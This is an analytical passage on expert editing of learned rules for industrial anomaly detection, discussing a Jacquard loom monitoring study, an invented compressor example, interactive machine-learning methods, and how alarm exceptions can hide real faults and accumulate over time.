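Risca and colleagues built a system that lets experts change the rules. It monitors the electricity supply of a Jacquard loom, which weaves patterns by controlling each lengthwise thread separately. AMRules learns rules that approximate the combined score of four streaming detectors. The stream of about 260,000 events contains three anomalous episodes.

The loom alternates between weaving and standing idle, and the detectors could mistake the change for a fault. Before AMRules had learned anything, Risca and colleagues used the experts' knowledge to write a fixed rule that recognizes zero load and suppresses alarms during it. This removes many false alarms, but it could also suppress the alarm for a fault that stops the motor, since that might look like zero load.

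With this rule in place, the best single detector had an AUC of 97.71 on a scale of 0 to 100. The others scored 45.77, 11.64 and 7.64. A score below 50 means the detector usually ranked normal events as more abnormal than the real anomalies. The combined score, after filtering out unreliable detectors and inconsistent results, was 99.46. The framework allows twelve ways of combining the detectors, so this score is optimistic if Risca and colleagues chose the combination that did best on the same three episodes.

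After each episode, a domain expert reviewed the learned rules, removed those that described known operating conditions or production changes, and refined others. Two rules remained:

- *Voltage collapse: the highest current is above its 99.5th percentile, and the lowest phase voltage is below 85% of its median.*
- *Waveform distortion: the highest current is above the same limit, the voltage has not fallen that far, and the current's harmonic distortion is above zero.*

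Harmonic distortion measures how far the current departs from a smooth sine wave. The voltage rule fits a severe overload or a short circuit.

| Episode | What the expert did afterwards | Voltage collapse | Waveform distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kept and refined the voltage rule | About 89% | Not reported |
| 2 | Added the distortion rule | About 60% | About 40% |
| 3 | Changed nothing | About 54% | About 46% |

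Risca and colleagues calculated these shares afterwards with the finished rules. They don't say whether the percentages refer to all events in an episode or only those the rules flagged. Either way, the voltage rule alone would have raised an alarm in the second episode, before the distortion rule existed. Only the third episode tested both rules together on new data.

By definition, 0.5% of events exceed a limit set at the 99.5th percentile, or about 1,300 events in a stream of this size. If an engineer recalculated the limit from a month without faults, 0.5% of that month's events would still exceed it. The distortion condition would exclude few of them, because a working loom's current is unlikely to be a perfect sine wave. The current limit should therefore stay fixed until someone has a reason to change it.

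Both AUC figures are for the detectors. Risca and colleagues don't report a score for the learned or edited rules, or how many false alarms the edited rules raise. They judge the edited version from a plot, in which the background fluctuates less and some previously masked anomalies reappear. The partner company kept the causes of the three episodes confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the rules point to the right fault.

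The edited rules are much cheaper to run. Applying them to the whole stream took about 12 seconds, compared with about 1,600 for AMRules.

### An edited rule set is a new detector

The experts' two rules may well be better than the original detectors, but they no longer describe them, although Risca and colleagues write that the surrogate distilled the detectors' decisions into these rules. The learned rules relied most on phase voltage, power factor and reactive power. Of these, only phase voltage appears in the experts' version, and both of the experts' rules require a high current. Anomalies that the combined score had missed also reappeared after the editing, whereas a faithful copy would have kept missing them.

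In this invented example for the compressor, the autoencoder flags 100 windows and the learned rules cover 80 of them. One rule covers 30 windows from harmless cold starts and overlaps with no other rule. The other rules cover the remaining 50 windows, 45 of which come from real faults. An engineer deletes the cold-start rule.

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the autoencoder's alarms covered | 80% | 50% |
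| Share of covered windows with a real fault | 56% | 90% |

The edited rules describe the machine's faults better but the autoencoder's behavior worse. At the next cold start, the mechanic will get an unexplained alarm if the autoencoder triggers the alarms, and no alarm if the edited rules do. It would be more useful to keep the rule and change its output to "cold start, usually harmless", so that the mechanic still learns why the autoencoder's reconstruction error rose.

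#### Why edit at all

A rule learner cannot learn much about compressors from three failures, and an experienced mechanic knows things that are not in the data. Yang (2019) makes this argument for RulesLearner, a tool for learning and editing rules that classify text. Experts rank the learned rules by precision and recall, read examples, and add or drop conditions, aiming for a model that works beyond its training data. A compressor expert would have quickly dropped the motor current condition that Jakobs and colleagues found was needed for only one window.

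Engineers can edit some rules without lowering the measured fidelity. Many flowmeter thresholds fit the MetroPT2 labels equally well, so an engineer can choose among them using knowledge of normal air consumption, which is a better guide to future leaks than the two recorded leaks.

Editing the rules is also fast. In *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations*, Daly, Mattetti and colleagues apply the user's changes on top of the original model, so the changes take effect without retraining. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) notes that the rules can then stay simple, because the model still makes the underlying prediction. For the compressor, this would mean keeping the autoencoder and adding a few exceptions to its output.

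*AIMEE* (2022) uses a slower method, which changes the training data to match the user's rules and then retrains the model. With an autoencoder, an engineer could add the harmless cold starts to the normal training windows. But the engineer couldn't teach it a new alarm this way, because it trains only on normal data, so that correction would have to remain a separate rule.

#### What editing can cost

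An exception meant to prevent false alarms can also suppress a real one. Suppose hot afternoons cause false alarms, so engineers tell the system to ignore any window in which the oil temperature exceeds 72 °C. During the June air leak, the oil temperature exceeded 72.16 °C in every failure window, so this exception would have suppressed the entire alarm.

Experts can also be wrong. *FROTE* (2022), a method for feeding expert rules back into a model's training, tests a case where the expert's only rule doesn't hold for the new data. Following the rule completely gave worse results than giving it less weight. The best weight depends on how far the rule is from the truth, which nobody knows in advance.

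The power-plant operators were more worried about giving feedback than about any other part of the dashboard. They feared that "chronic dissenters" would reject every alarm and that the system would eventually stop showing real anomalies as a result. They also expected colleagues to leave conflicting notes about the same anomaly. A workshop could reduce both problems by requiring a second person to approve each exception.

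Exceptions also tend to stay in place after they are no longer needed. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U (2026) examined nine years of changes to a public collection of security detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% were still in force three years after being added. People add an exclusion to deal with a noisy alarm that day, but removing one requires knowing why it is there, and usually nobody is assigned to do that. These rules were for computer security, but people in a railway workshop have much the same incentives.

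Before accepting an exception, an engineer can run it on the recorded failures and reject it if it hides any of them. This test would have caught the oil temperature exception at once, but it can't catch an exception that would hide a kind of fault that has never occurred. Each exception should also have a stated reason and an end date. For example, an exception made for a faulty sensor should end on the day the workshop replaces the sensor.
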